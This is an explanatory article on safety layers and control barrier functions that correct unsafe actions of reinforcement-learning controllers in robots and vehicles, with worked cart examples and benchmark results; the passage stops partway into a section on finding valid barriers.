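# Safety layers that correct unsafe actions in reinforcement learning, and the dynamics models they need

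## What a safety layer does

A safety layer sits between a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, and the machine it drives. At every step, the layer receives the controller's proposed action and passes on either that action or a safe replacement. Engineers use safety layers where a single bad action can do damage, such as in robots, vehicles, drones and cooling plants. Safety layers are also called safety filters or shields. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, describes a safety layer as a monitor that evaluates the proposed action and an intervention that changes or replaces it.

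To judge an action, the layer needs a prediction of its effects. Designs differ mainly in how they obtain that prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the layer can approve an unsafe action or block a harmless one.

### Learning by trial and error

The state describes the controlled system at one moment, for example its position and speed. The action is what the controller does next, such as a motor torque or a valve setting. After each action the system moves to a new state and the controller collects a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The policy is the rule that proposes an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected return,

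$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation is an average over everything random in the process, such as the starting state and disturbances along the way.

In most applications, the learning algorithm starts without the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. It has to explore, which means trying actions and observing the results. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and training usually needs several bad outcomes to steer it away from a bad action. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that as long as the dynamics are uncertain, so are the consequences of any action, which makes every interaction a kind of exploration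 that may end in catastrophe. Such a failure is harmless in a video game but can destroy a physical machine.

### Why penalties and averages are not enough

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) considers systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below their thresholds at all times. It argues that subtracting a penalty from the reward after each violation is inadequate for these systems, because the controller learns from the penalty only after incurring it. Even with a carefully shaped reward, the controller must violate the limit often enough for the bad result to propagate back to the earlier states and actions that caused it.

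The size of the penalty matters too. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large it must be in a deterministic system. Suppose that a violation ends the task and costs $C$ at every step from then on, and that at most $H^*$ steps can pass between the moment when failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. An optimal policy then never takes an unsafe action if

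$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 10 steps calls for a penalty of about 0.11 per step, and a delay of 100 steps for about 1.73. The longer the controller can go on collecting reward after sealing its fate, the more the eventual failure has to hurt. But the result concerns an optimal policy, and computing one requires the dynamics. A policy halfway through training has no such property.

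In practice, engineers tune the penalty by hand. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which a small weight on safety can permit violations and a large one can make the policy overcautious. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that even with a well-chosen penalty, a trained policy has no safety guarantee in states unlike those it met in training.

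A second remedy is to take safety out of the reward and put a limit on it. Each step receives a cost $c_t$, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le d.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the most popular formulations, partly because the constraint has the same mathematical form as the return, so many of the same methods apply to both. Its weakness is that it limits only the expected cost, which still allows some episodes to end in a crash. For example, if there is no discounting, an episode ends at the first crash, and $d = 0.1$, a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten meets the limit exactly. Setting $d = 0$ rules this out in theory, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. However,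 many algorithms of this type satisfy their limit only once training has converged. The method of Vignola and colleagues keeps every training episode within the limit with high probability, but it still limits an expected cost.

Many physical limits are of another kind. A state-wise constraint must hold at every step:

$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. This limit has to hold for every glass, because a good average would still allow some to break. A safety layer enforces such limits by correcting each unsafe action individually, both during and after training.

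### The cart and the wall

Consider a cart driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed. Its action is an acceleration, and its brakes can slow it at up to 4 m/s². The safety signal, the measured quantity that must stay within a limit, is the distance, because the cart may stop at the wall but must not run into it.

At speed $v$ the cart needs $v^2/(2 \times 4)$ metres to stop. If it is 10 m from the wall and moving at 8 m/s, it needs 8 m, so it can stop with 2 m to spare. At 9 m/s it needs 10.1 m, so even with the brakes fully on from this moment, it will hit the wall two seconds later at about 1 m/s. It has not violated any constraint yet, so a monitor that checks only the present distance will not detect the problem before the impact.

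A state is recoverable if some sequence of available actions from it avoids failure. The cart's state is recoverable at 8 m/s and irrecoverable at 9 m/s. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no rule now can make failure unavoidable later. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) divides states into unsafe states, irrecoverable states and states from which a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Its example of an irrecoverable state is a fast car on a slippery surface.

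In this literature, "safe state" sometimes means any state without a failure and sometimes only a recoverable one. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call recoverable states "viable" and illustrate the difference with a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back up. In their terms, the car is safe because it has not crashed, but it is not viable. Zhang and colleagues use "feasible" to mean much the same as "viable".

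If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no policy is certain to avoid failure forever, so Eisele and colleagues call a state recoverable if some policy avoids failure with high probability over a fixed number of steps. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which one given policy must bring the system to a known safe region within a set time. This is easier to check because only one policy has to be simulated, but the recoverable set can be much smaller. If the cart's emergency routine braked at only 2 m/s², the cart would need 16 m to stop from 8 m/s, and the first of the two states above would fall outside the set.

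An engineer can usually say which states count as failures, but which states are recoverable also depends on the dynamics. If the floor were wet and the cart could brake at no more than 3 m/s², the cart moving at 8 m/s would need 10.7 m to stop, so it too would hit the wall, even though the wall is in the same place.

### The nearest safe action

The safe action set in a state contains the actions that satisfy the constraint now and lead to a recoverable state. Without the second condition, the layer could allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose that the layer acts ten times a second and checks only whether the cart will still be short of the wall at the next step. At 9 m/s, it would let the cart coast until the wall was 0.9 m away. Full braking would then shorten the cart's path over the next tenth of a second by only 2 cm, and the cart would soon hit the wall.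 The second condition prevents this because every recoverable state has at least one safe action, and executing a safe action leads to another recoverable state. Krasowski and colleagues prove their basic safety proposition by this induction.

Action projection picks from this set the action closest to the proposal. If $\pi(s)$ is the action that the policy proposes in state $s$ and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the safe action set, the layer executes

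$$a_{\text{exec}} = \underset{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}{\arg\min}\; \|a - \pi(s)\|^2.$$

If the proposed action is already safe, it is also the closest safe action, so the layer does not change it. Dalal and colleagues added this calculation to the end of the policy network as an extra layer, which they called a safety layer.

The cart shows how it works. Let it be 9 m from the wall at 8 m/s, with the layer again acting every 0.1 s. An acceleration $a$ is safe if the distance left after the step is at least the new stopping distance:

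$$9 - 0.8 - 0.005a \;\ge\; \frac{(8 + 0.1a)^2}{8}.$$

This holds for accelerations up to about 0.97 m/s². If the policy proposes gentle braking, the layer leaves the action unchanged. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the layer executes 0.97 m/s² instead. At the next step, a tenth of a second later, the stopping distance equals the distance left, and full braking is the only safe action. Making the smallest possible correction has therefore led to the largest one a step later. Zhang and colleagues criticise projection for minimising the deviation at the present step without considering the long-run return.

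Irrecoverable states raise a second difficulty, because the safe action set is empty and the formula has no solution. The cart at 10 m and 9 m/s should brake fully, since this cuts its impact speed from 9 m/s to about 1 m/s. Projection alone does not select that action, so a designer has to add a rule for such states.

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the executed action safe, one of which is projection. Another, action replacement, also checks the action the policy proposes, but if that action fails the check, the layer executes a safe action that need not be related to it. The substitute can be drawn at random from the set of safe actions or come from a fixed failsafe controller. For the cart, that controller would brake, so a proposal of 2 m/s² would become −4 m/s². Replacement is cruder than projection, but it needs only a yes-or-no check and one action known to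 be safe, whereas projection has to search the whole safe set for the action nearest to the proposal. When computing that set takes too long, a failsafe controller is the only workable option. Replacement also did best on average in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues.

Action masking intervenes earlier, by letting the policy choose only among safe actions. With a finite list of actions, the layer sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. With continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the policy's whole output range onto a range of safe actions. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. Suppose the cart's acceleration can range from −4 to 4 m/s². The safe actions in the last example run from −4 to 0.97, but the largest safe range centred on zero runs from −0.97 to 0.97, so the mask would forbid hard braking.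 If every safe action is a braking action, no safe range centred on zero exists. More flexible descriptions of the safe set could avoid this, but would require more computation. Masking in any form also requires identifying a good part of the safe action set before the policy acts, since a policy with only one or two permitted actions has little to learn from.

### Where the prediction comes from

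Judging each action in the cart example required knowing how the cart moves, both to find the state the action leads to and to decide whether that state is recoverable. A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. There are several ways to obtain one, or to do without one.

The oldest way to get a model is to write down the equations of motion, as with the cart. Many filters based on barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe region, start from such equations. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model for hard guarantees, which means that the outcomes it predicts must include everything the real system can do. The model may be simpler than the system. A layer that uses such a model never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

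The dynamics model can be learned from logged data instead of derived from equations. Dalal and colleagues used records of single steps (a state, the action taken and the state that followed) to learn how the safety signal changes over one step, and did not model the rest of the system. Eisele and colleagues learned a model that predicts the full next state, and trained their filter to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain.

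Some designers have a simulator that can return the result of an action without exposing any equations. Zhao and colleagues list a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system, among the assumptions behind the methods they survey. The other assumptions include fully known dynamics, a simple geometric model of a vehicle, a cost that is linear in the action, and a perfectly learned model.

The last source is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates future failure directly from a state and an action. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one on recorded examples of constraint violations; without discounting, its output is the probability of a later violation. Such a critic needs no separate dynamics model when it runs, only because it takes the action as an input. Zhang and colleagues note that a function that scores states alone can identify recoverable states but cannot rank candidate actions,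 because that requires knowing which state each action leads to. The critic learns the dynamics implicitly from its training data, which must include failures that happened on a real machine or in simulation.

All of these sources bring in knowledge from outside the run that the layer is protecting, and some such knowledge is necessary. Vignola and colleagues state that nobody can certify any policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. In their method, the prior knowledge can come from an offline dataset or a simulator, provided that the engineer can also meaningfully bound how far it departs from the real system.

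## Linear safety layers learned from data

A safety layer projects an action by finding the nearest safe one, and it has to do this in a fraction of a second. If every constraint is linear in the action, the search is a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), which standard solvers can solve exactly and quickly. Two early safety layers relied on linear constraints. OptLayer used constraints that engineers wrote by hand for one robot, while the layer of Dalal and colleagues learned its constraints from data.

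### OptLayer's hand-written constraints

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, built a layer for an industrial arm with six joints. The policy's action is a list of six numbers, the change in each joint angle over the next step. The layer replaces the proposal $\pi(s)$ with the solution of

$$\min_{a}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|a-\pi(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ga \le h,$$

where each row of the matrix $G$ and the vector $h$ expresses one limit.

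The rows for the velocity limits are the simplest. The change in a joint's angle, divided by the length of the step, must not exceed the joint's maximum speed, so these rows never change. The position limits depend on the current angle. For example, a joint at 170° with a stop at 180° can turn at most 10° further. The torque limits require a dynamics model. The equations of motion give the torque each joint needs for a given acceleration, and the acceleration over the coming step depends on the action and the joint's current speed. The torque is therefore a linear function of the action plus a constant, and the system recalculates the coefficients at every step from the arm's physical parameters. The upper and lower limits on position, velocity and torque for six joints make 36 constraints.

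Another 20 constraints prevent collisions. Each one covers a pair of objects, such as the gripper and the forearm, and takes effect when the distance $d$ between them falls below a threshold $d_M$. It then requires

$$\dot d \;\ge\; -\xi\,\frac{d-d_m}{d_M-d_m},$$

where $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes, $d_m$ is a minimum distance and $\xi$ sets the permitted speed of approach. Suppose that $d_M$ is 20 cm, $d_m$ is 5 cm and $\xi$ is 0.3 m/s. The gripper may then approach an obstacle at 0.3 m/s from 20 cm away, but only at 0.15 m/s from 12.5 cm. At 5 cm it must stop approaching, and any closer it must back away.

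To show why they wanted hard constraints, Pham and colleagues first trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach for targets, with a penalty for hitting an obstacle. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid collisions, because the best strategy was to rush to the target and risk hitting the obstacle, which started a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, the arm stayed near its starting position and did not reach for the targets.

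With OptLayer, the simulated six-joint arm trained for 7,000 episodes without a collision, whereas the same arm without the layer did not learn to avoid collisions effectively. Solving the quadratic program added 4 ms to each step. On the real arm, a policy trained in simulation without the layer reached its target but knocked over a balloon on the way. Another policy trained from scratch on the real arm for six hours, with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never touched the cake. This task was simplified, since neither the cake nor the target moved.

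These constraints required a lot of prior knowledge. The joint limits came from standard robot description files, which manufacturers often publish, but the team modeled the collision shapes of the arm's links by hand and tracked the obstacle with a camera. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that constraints are hard to formulate when the dynamics model is uncertain, and that even a well-defined constraint may depend on the accuracy of the vision system. For a cooling plant, an engineer would have to write down how every valve and fan affects every temperature.

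### A linear model of the safety signal

Dalal and colleagues replaced the hand-written constraints with a model that they fitted to data. For each safety signal, they approximated the value after the next step as

$$c(s') \;\approx\; c(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

where $c(s)$ is the signal's present value and $s'$ is the next state. The vector $g(s)$ has one entry for each component of the action, and each entry estimates how much the signal rises when that component increases by one unit. A neural network calculates $g(s)$ from the state. The prediction is therefore linear in the action, but the slope can vary in complicated ways from state to state. For a signal with a lower limit, such as the distance to a wall, the same method works with the sign reversed.

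The network learns from records of single steps $(s, a, s')$. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')} \left(c(s') - c(s) - g(s)^\top a\right)^2.$$

The team produced the records by starting the simulated machine at a random point and having it take uniformly random actions until time ran out or the machine violated a constraint. The records do not have to come from any particular policy. This matters in industry, where logs usually come from plants run by people or complicated software, whose rules nobody can write down. A network with one hidden layer of ten neurons was enough for every task, and continuing to train the model alongside the policy brought no benefit.

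The formula predicts that the signal will stay the same if the action is zero. This works for a machine whose action sets its speed directly, but not for a machine with momentum, such as the cart, whose action is an acceleration. At 8 m/s the cart covers 0.8 m in a tenth of a second even if the acceleration is zero, and each 1 m/s² of acceleration changes this by only 5 mm. If the training actions are random and average zero, the best fit for $g$ captures the 5 mm effect and leaves the 0.8 m as unexplained error.

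### The closed-form correction

Once the model is linear, the layer has to solve

$$\min_a\; \tfrac12\|a-\pi(s)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s)+g(s)^\top a \le w,$$

where $w$ is the limit. OptLayer would pass this to a solver. Dalal and colleagues instead derived a formula for the answer, on the assumption that at most one constraint is active, meaning that at most one limit forces a change to the action.

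The derivation uses a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which measures how strongly the limit pushes the action away from the proposal. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint:

$$L(a,\lambda) = \tfrac12\|a-\pi(s)\|^2 + \lambda\left(c(s)+g(s)^\top a-w\right).$$

At the optimum, the derivative with respect to the action is zero, which gives

$$a^* = \pi(s)-\lambda\, g(s).$$

The layer therefore moves the action in the direction that lowers the signal fastest. The optimum must also satisfy

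$$\lambda\left(c(s)+g(s)^\top a^*-w\right)=0.$$

Either $\lambda$ is zero and the proposal stands, or the predicted signal lands exactly on the limit. In the second case, substituting $a^*$ into $c(s)+g(s)^\top a^*=w$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit, divided by the squared length of $g(s)$. A single formula covers both cases:

$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top\pi(s)-w}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

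The objective is convex and the constraint is linear, so an action that meets these conditions is the global optimum. When there are several signals, the layer calculates a multiplier for each and applies only the correction with the largest one.

Consider a machine with two controls and a temperature scaled so that its limit is 1. The present temperature is 0.8, the model gives $g=(0.5,\,0.2)$, and the policy proposes $(1,\,0)$. The predicted temperature is $0.8+0.5=1.3$, which is 0.3 too high. The squared length of $g$ is $0.25+0.04=0.29$, so

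$$\lambda^*=\frac{0.3}{0.29}\approx 1.034, \qquad a^*=(1,0)-1.034\,(0.5,\,0.2)\approx(0.483,\,-0.207).$$

The new action raises the predicted temperature by $0.5\times0.483-0.2\times0.207=0.2$, exactly to the limit. The layer could also have met the limit by turning down only the first control, to 0.4, but that would have changed the action by 0.6, compared with 0.557 for adjusting both controls.

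The formula takes about three lines of code. It is also differentiable almost everywhere, so a training algorithm can pass gradients through it to the policy.

### The 2018 experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball follows a target that jumps every two seconds, either along a line or inside a cube, and the action sets the ball's velocity. In the other two, a spaceship flies to a fixed target, either between two parallel walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena, and the action sets its thrust. An episode ends when the ball leaves its region or the ship's bow touches a wall.

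The layer's limits were inside the true boundaries. The ball's region has sides of length 1, and the layer started correcting 0.1 from each edge. In the spaceship tasks, the corridor's walls are 1 apart, and the margin was 0.05.

For each task, the team trained the signal model on 1,000 episodes of random actions and then trained a policy with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. With the safety layer, they counted no violations in any run across ten random seeds per task. This count excludes the random-action episodes, in which the ball or the ship could cross the boundary. Dalal and colleagues answer that a plant operator can set a cautious limit below the real one while collecting data, and let a backup controller take over whenever the plant reaches the cautious limit.

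The team compared the layer with reward shaping, in which the policy receives a penalty whenever it comes too close to a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23. At every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, and the best width varied between tasks without any pattern. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty made the results worse than plain DDPG, and only the runs with the safety layer learned to reach the target. These tasks give a reward only at the target, so a ship that keeps hitting walls rarely collects one. The layer let the ship explore safely until it found the target. However, the layer also used data from 1,000 earlier episodes that the reward-shaping runs did not have, which may explain some of the gap.

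Dalal and colleagues also tried pre-training the signal model on data in which the machine repeated a single random action for a whole episode, instead of drawing a new one at each step. The model predicted the signal more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse. They conclude that the variety of the actions matters more than a low prediction error.

The cart example suggests a reason. If the cart starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it reaches 4 m/s and covers 0.41 m in the next tenth of a second. Almost all of this distance comes from the speed it has already built up. But when every episode has a constant acceleration, speed and acceleration tend to rise together, and the model can attribute the whole 0.41 m to the present action. Its estimate is then 0.205 m for each 1 m/s², which is 41 times the true effect. The model fits the data well, but a layer that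 overestimates the effect of its corrections by a factor of 41 will make them far too small. The layer needs accurate predictions of how the signal would change under a different action, and a low average error on the recorded actions does not guarantee them.

### Non-linear effects and multiple limits

The method assumes that the safety signal responds linearly to the action, that no more than one limit is active at a time, and that an action's effect on safety appears within one step.

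Many physical systems respond almost linearly over a short step, and Dalal and colleagues note that linear approximations are well accepted in fields such as aircraft design. But the approximation can fail completely. For example, a motor's heating grows with the square of its current, whichever way the current flows. If the training currents are random and symmetric around zero, the best linear fit has a slope of zero, so the model predicts that the current has no effect on the temperature, and the layer lets every current through.

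A more flexible model would avoid this, but it makes the correction harder to compute. Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that takes both the state and the action as inputs. It corrected unsafe actions, but there was no formula for the correction, so the layer had to search for a safe action by gradient descent at every step. The search was slow and numerically unstable, and it could settle on an action that was only locally the best.

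The single-constraint assumption fails when two limits bind at once, as they can in a corner. Suppose each of two controls affects a separate signal, neither control may exceed 0.5, and the policy proposes $(1,\,0.8)$. The multipliers are 0.5 and 0.3, and the layer applies only the larger correction. It executes $(0.5,\,0.8)$, which still exceeds the second limit. The correct projection is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. In the spaceship and ball tasks, corners caused no problems because each wall had its own constraint and usually only one wall was close.

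For other systems, one remedy is to merge the signals, for example by modelling only the distance to the nearest wall. Dalal and colleagues tried this with two constraints in their simplest task and got similar results, but left larger groups of signals to future work. If only a few constraints can be active at once, the layer can also try every combination of them and keep the best action that satisfies all the constraints.

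The general remedy is to solve the full quadratic program, as OptLayer does, but this requires a solver, which the closed-form version does not. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) calls the time this takes the main drawback of safety layers but gives no measurements. OptLayer handled 56 constraints in about 4 ms on an arm that acts every 100 ms, so the delay need not be a serious obstacle for similar machines.

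### Effects that take more than one step

The third assumption fails on the cart because a layer that checks only the next step intervenes too late. Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 8 m/s, and the layer acts every 0.1 s and predicts the next distance exactly. Even under full acceleration, the cart would still be 0.18 m from the wall at the next step, so the layer does not correct the action.

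If the cart coasts, after one step it will be 0.2 m from the wall and moving fast enough to cover 0.8 m in the next step. To keep the cart short of the wall, the layer would then need a deceleration of 120 m/s², thirty times what the brakes can deliver. The closed-form solution puts no bounds on the action, so the layer would output this deceleration anyway. With the learned linear model, the layer would react even later, because the model leaves out the distance that the cart covers by coasting. At 0.2 m from the wall, the layer would still allow every action.

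OptLayer has a similar weakness. Its position limits apply only to the next joint angle, so a joint moving quickly towards its stop may need more torque to halt than the torque limits allow. The quadratic program then has no solution.

Dalal and colleagues recognise that some actions have long-term effects, and that keeping every state safe may be impossible in general. They therefore restrict the method to physical systems in which adjusting one or a few actions is enough, and leave some slack in the limits. The margins in their experiments provided this slack and also made up for part of what the linear model leaves out. Once the spaceship has crossed the tightened limit, the model predicts that at zero thrust the ship will stay on the wrong side. The layer therefore applies thrust away from the wall, even though the model does not account for the ship's drift.

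Damping, which all four tasks include, also helps. Drag slows a coasting ship and limits its top speed, so the ship never needs a long distance to stop.

The margin a machine needs depends on its speed. Suppose the cart brakes as hard as it can whenever the layer's correction exceeds the braking limit. If drag kept the cart below 1 m/s, a margin of 12.5 cm would be enough for it to stop. At 8 m/s it needs 8 m. A fixed margin has to suit the highest speed, so a cart that can reach 8 m/s would have to stay 8 m away from the wall even at low speed. A margin that shrinks as the cart slows down would solve this, but setting it requires knowing how the cart brakes over many steps.

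### Results in SafeRL-Kit and GUARD

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, later tested the linear layer and four other safe learning methods on two harder tasks, both simulated driving, with five random seeds each. In the first, a small race car earns rewards for driving along an avenue but must stay below 1.5 m/s. In the second, which uses the MetaDrive simulator, a car must reach markers along a road in dense traffic without colliding or leaving the road. The cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 for every other step.

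In the speed task, the policy with the safety layer had an average cost of 76.3 in episodes of at most 500 steps. An unconstrained policy exceeded the limit at almost every step, so the layer prevented most violations. Exact Penalty Optimization, Zhang and colleagues' own method, trains the policy with a fixed penalty on its predicted future cost. It reduced the average cost to 5.4 and earned slightly more reward than the safety layer. In traffic, the average cost was 12.9 with the safety layer and 4.3 with Exact Penalty Optimization, and both had a success rate of 73%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety layer's higher cost to errors in the linear approximation and to a correction that looks only one step ahead.

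This test put the linear layer at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the original method relies on a signal that changes smoothly, such as a temperature, but the cost here jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, which a linear function of the action cannot represent. The cost is also the same at 1.0 m/s as at 1.49 m/s, so it does not show how close the car is to the limit. The speed itself would have been a more suitable signal. Second, SafeRL-Kit trained the linear model alongside the policy instead of beforehand on random actions, though it switched on the corrections only after a warm-up period.

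Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the layer on a wider range of robots in the *GUARD* benchmark. They compared TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, with and without the layer. In the benchmark's "Goal" task, the robot must reach a series of positions while avoiding eight hazardous areas. The table gives the average cost and reward per episode at the end of training, across two random seeds.

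| Robot | Action components | Cost, TRPO alone | Cost, with layer | Reward, TRPO alone | Reward, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 7.46 | 3.52 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Swimmer | 2 | 11.41 | 4.45 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Three-joint arm | 3 | 23.86 | 0.48 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Drone | 4 | 1.68 | 0.20 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 5 | 7.35 | 8.94 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Six-joint arm | 6 | 15.01 | 14.18 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
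| Humanoid | 6 | 8.23 | 10.15 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8 | 7.97 | 45.98 | 59.4 | 24.1 |
| Walker (two legs) | 10 | 9.81 | 12.74 | 56.7 | 40.0 |

On the drone and the three-joint arm, the layer removed most of the cost. It did better on both than a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of a cost penalty during training and ended with costs of 1.05 and 2.14. On all four of the legged robots, however, the cost was higher with the layer than without it. For the Ant it was almost six times as high, while the Lagrangian method reduced the Ant's cost to 2.80. The layer also lowered the reward on every robot.

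Zhao and colleagues attribute the Ant's result to its highly non-linear dynamics, which make the linear approximation inaccurate. If the approximation's slope is wrong, the layer may replace a harmless action with a dangerous one. The Walker has more joints than the Ant but its cost rose much less, so the number of joints alone does not explain the pattern. The Ant's result also depended on the task. When the Ant had to push a ball to a goal, the layer raised its cost from 9.5 to 47.8. When it had to keep moving targets out of a protected area, the layer lowered its cost from 46.2 to 14.8, but the reward fell from 66 to −15.

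The training data may have contributed to these failures. GUARD fitted the linear model to data from the first third of training, when TRPO ran without constraints, so the actions came from a policy that was already improving at its task. Dalal and colleagues used uniformly random actions, and found that the layer performs worse when the actions in its training data vary less.

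## Barrier functions and filters built for one vehicle

A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is non-negative inside a safe region. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall as the machine nears the region's edge, so the safety margin can change with the machine's speed. Calculating how fast $h$ falls requires the machine's equations of motion, so the filter is specific to that machine.

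### The barrier condition

The standard theory covers control-affine systems, whose state changes at the rate

$$\dot s = f(s) + B(s)\,a.$$

The drift $f(s)$ is the state's rate of change when the action is zero, and the matrix $B(s)$ describes how each component of the action affects that rate. For the cart, with distance $d$ and speed $v$, the equations are $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=a$. The drift shortens the distance at the current speed, and the action directly changes only the speed.

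Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea back to a theorem from the 1940s. Nagumo showed that a system stays in the region $h\ge 0$ if and only if $\dot h\ge 0$ everywhere on the region's edge. The theorem puts no limit on the action before the system reaches the edge. Some later methods required $\dot h\ge 0$ throughout the region, which is stricter than necessary, because $h$ could then never fall at all. The current definition lets $h$ fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero:

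$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h.$$

The engineer chooses the rate constant $\kappa>0$. (The general theory allows $\kappa h$ to be replaced by any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h=0$.) Under this condition, the derivative of $h e^{\kappa t}$, which is $(\dot h+\kappa h)e^{\kappa t}$, is never negative. Therefore $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, and a system that starts inside the region stays inside. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, $h$ becomes negative and must rise to satisfy the condition, so the filter drives the system back toward the region.

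The chain rule turns this into a constraint on the action:

$$\dot h = \nabla h(s)^\top f(s) + \nabla h(s)^\top B(s)\,a,$$

where $\nabla h(s)$ lists the slope of $h$ with respect to each state variable. When the filter acts, it knows the state, so everything here except $a$ is a fixed number. The constraint is linear in the action, and the filter solves the quadratic program

$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\|a-\pi(s)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)^\top B(s)\,a \;\ge\; -\kappa h(s)-\nabla h(s)^\top f(s).$$

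The dynamics model enters the program only through this constraint. The drift $f$ determines how much correction is needed, and $B$ determines how much each component of the action can contribute to it. The model also matters when the engineer designs $h$, because $h$ has to separate recoverable states from irrecoverable ones.

With one constraint and no limits on the action, the barrier program has a closed-form solution much like the formula of Dalal and colleagues. They learned a counterpart of $\nabla h^\top B$ from data, but their formula has no drift term to account for coasting. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied barrier programs to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

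### Stopping distance as a barrier

A good barrier for the cart is the distance it would have left after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2\times 4}.$$

Its rate of change is $\dot h=-v-\tfrac{v}{4}a$. Substituting this into the barrier condition and solving for the acceleration gives

$$a \;\le\; 4\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v}-1\right).$$

Let $\kappa$ be 1 per second. At 10 m from the wall and 8 m/s, $h$ is 2 m and the bound is $4(2/8-1)=-3$, so the filter requires braking of at least 3 m/s². At 20 m and the same speed, $h$ is 12 m and the filter permits acceleration up to 2 m/s². At this speed the bound is zero at 16 m, twice the stopping distance, and the cart must brake if it is any closer.

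When $h$ is zero, the bound is −4 m/s² at any speed, which is the most the brakes can deliver. So the filter never requires more braking than the cart has, as long as the cart starts in a recoverable state. At 10 m and 9 m/s, $h$ is −0.125 m and the bound is about −4.06 m/s². No available action satisfies the constraint, because the cart can no longer avoid the wall.

The rate constant $\kappa$ determines how early the filter intervenes. At 9 m and 8 m/s, action projection with a step of 0.1 s allowed accelerations up to 0.97 m/s². In the same state, the barrier filter with $\kappa=1$ requires braking of at least 3.5 m/s². With $\kappa=10$, it allows accelerations up to 1 m/s², almost the same as projection, because a rate of 10 per second lets the cart use up its whole reserve in about one 0.1 s step. A smaller constant makes corrections earlier and gentler but restricts the policy more.

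The proof assumes that the filter enforces the condition continuously, but a computer acts at intervals. Suppose the cart is at rest 3 cm from the wall. Because its speed is zero, $\dot h$ is zero whatever the action, and the condition permits full acceleration. If the cart accelerates at 4 m/s² for 0.1 s, it ends up 1 cm from the wall at 0.4 m/s and needs 2 cm to stop. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) notes that checks at intervals still guarantee safety if the dynamics are smooth enough and the controller acts fast enough. A small margin in $h$ would also prevent this collision.

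### Why a valid barrier is hard to find

A barrier is valid if every state in its region has at least one available action that satisfies the constraint. The stopping-distance barrier is valid, but many plausible functions are not.

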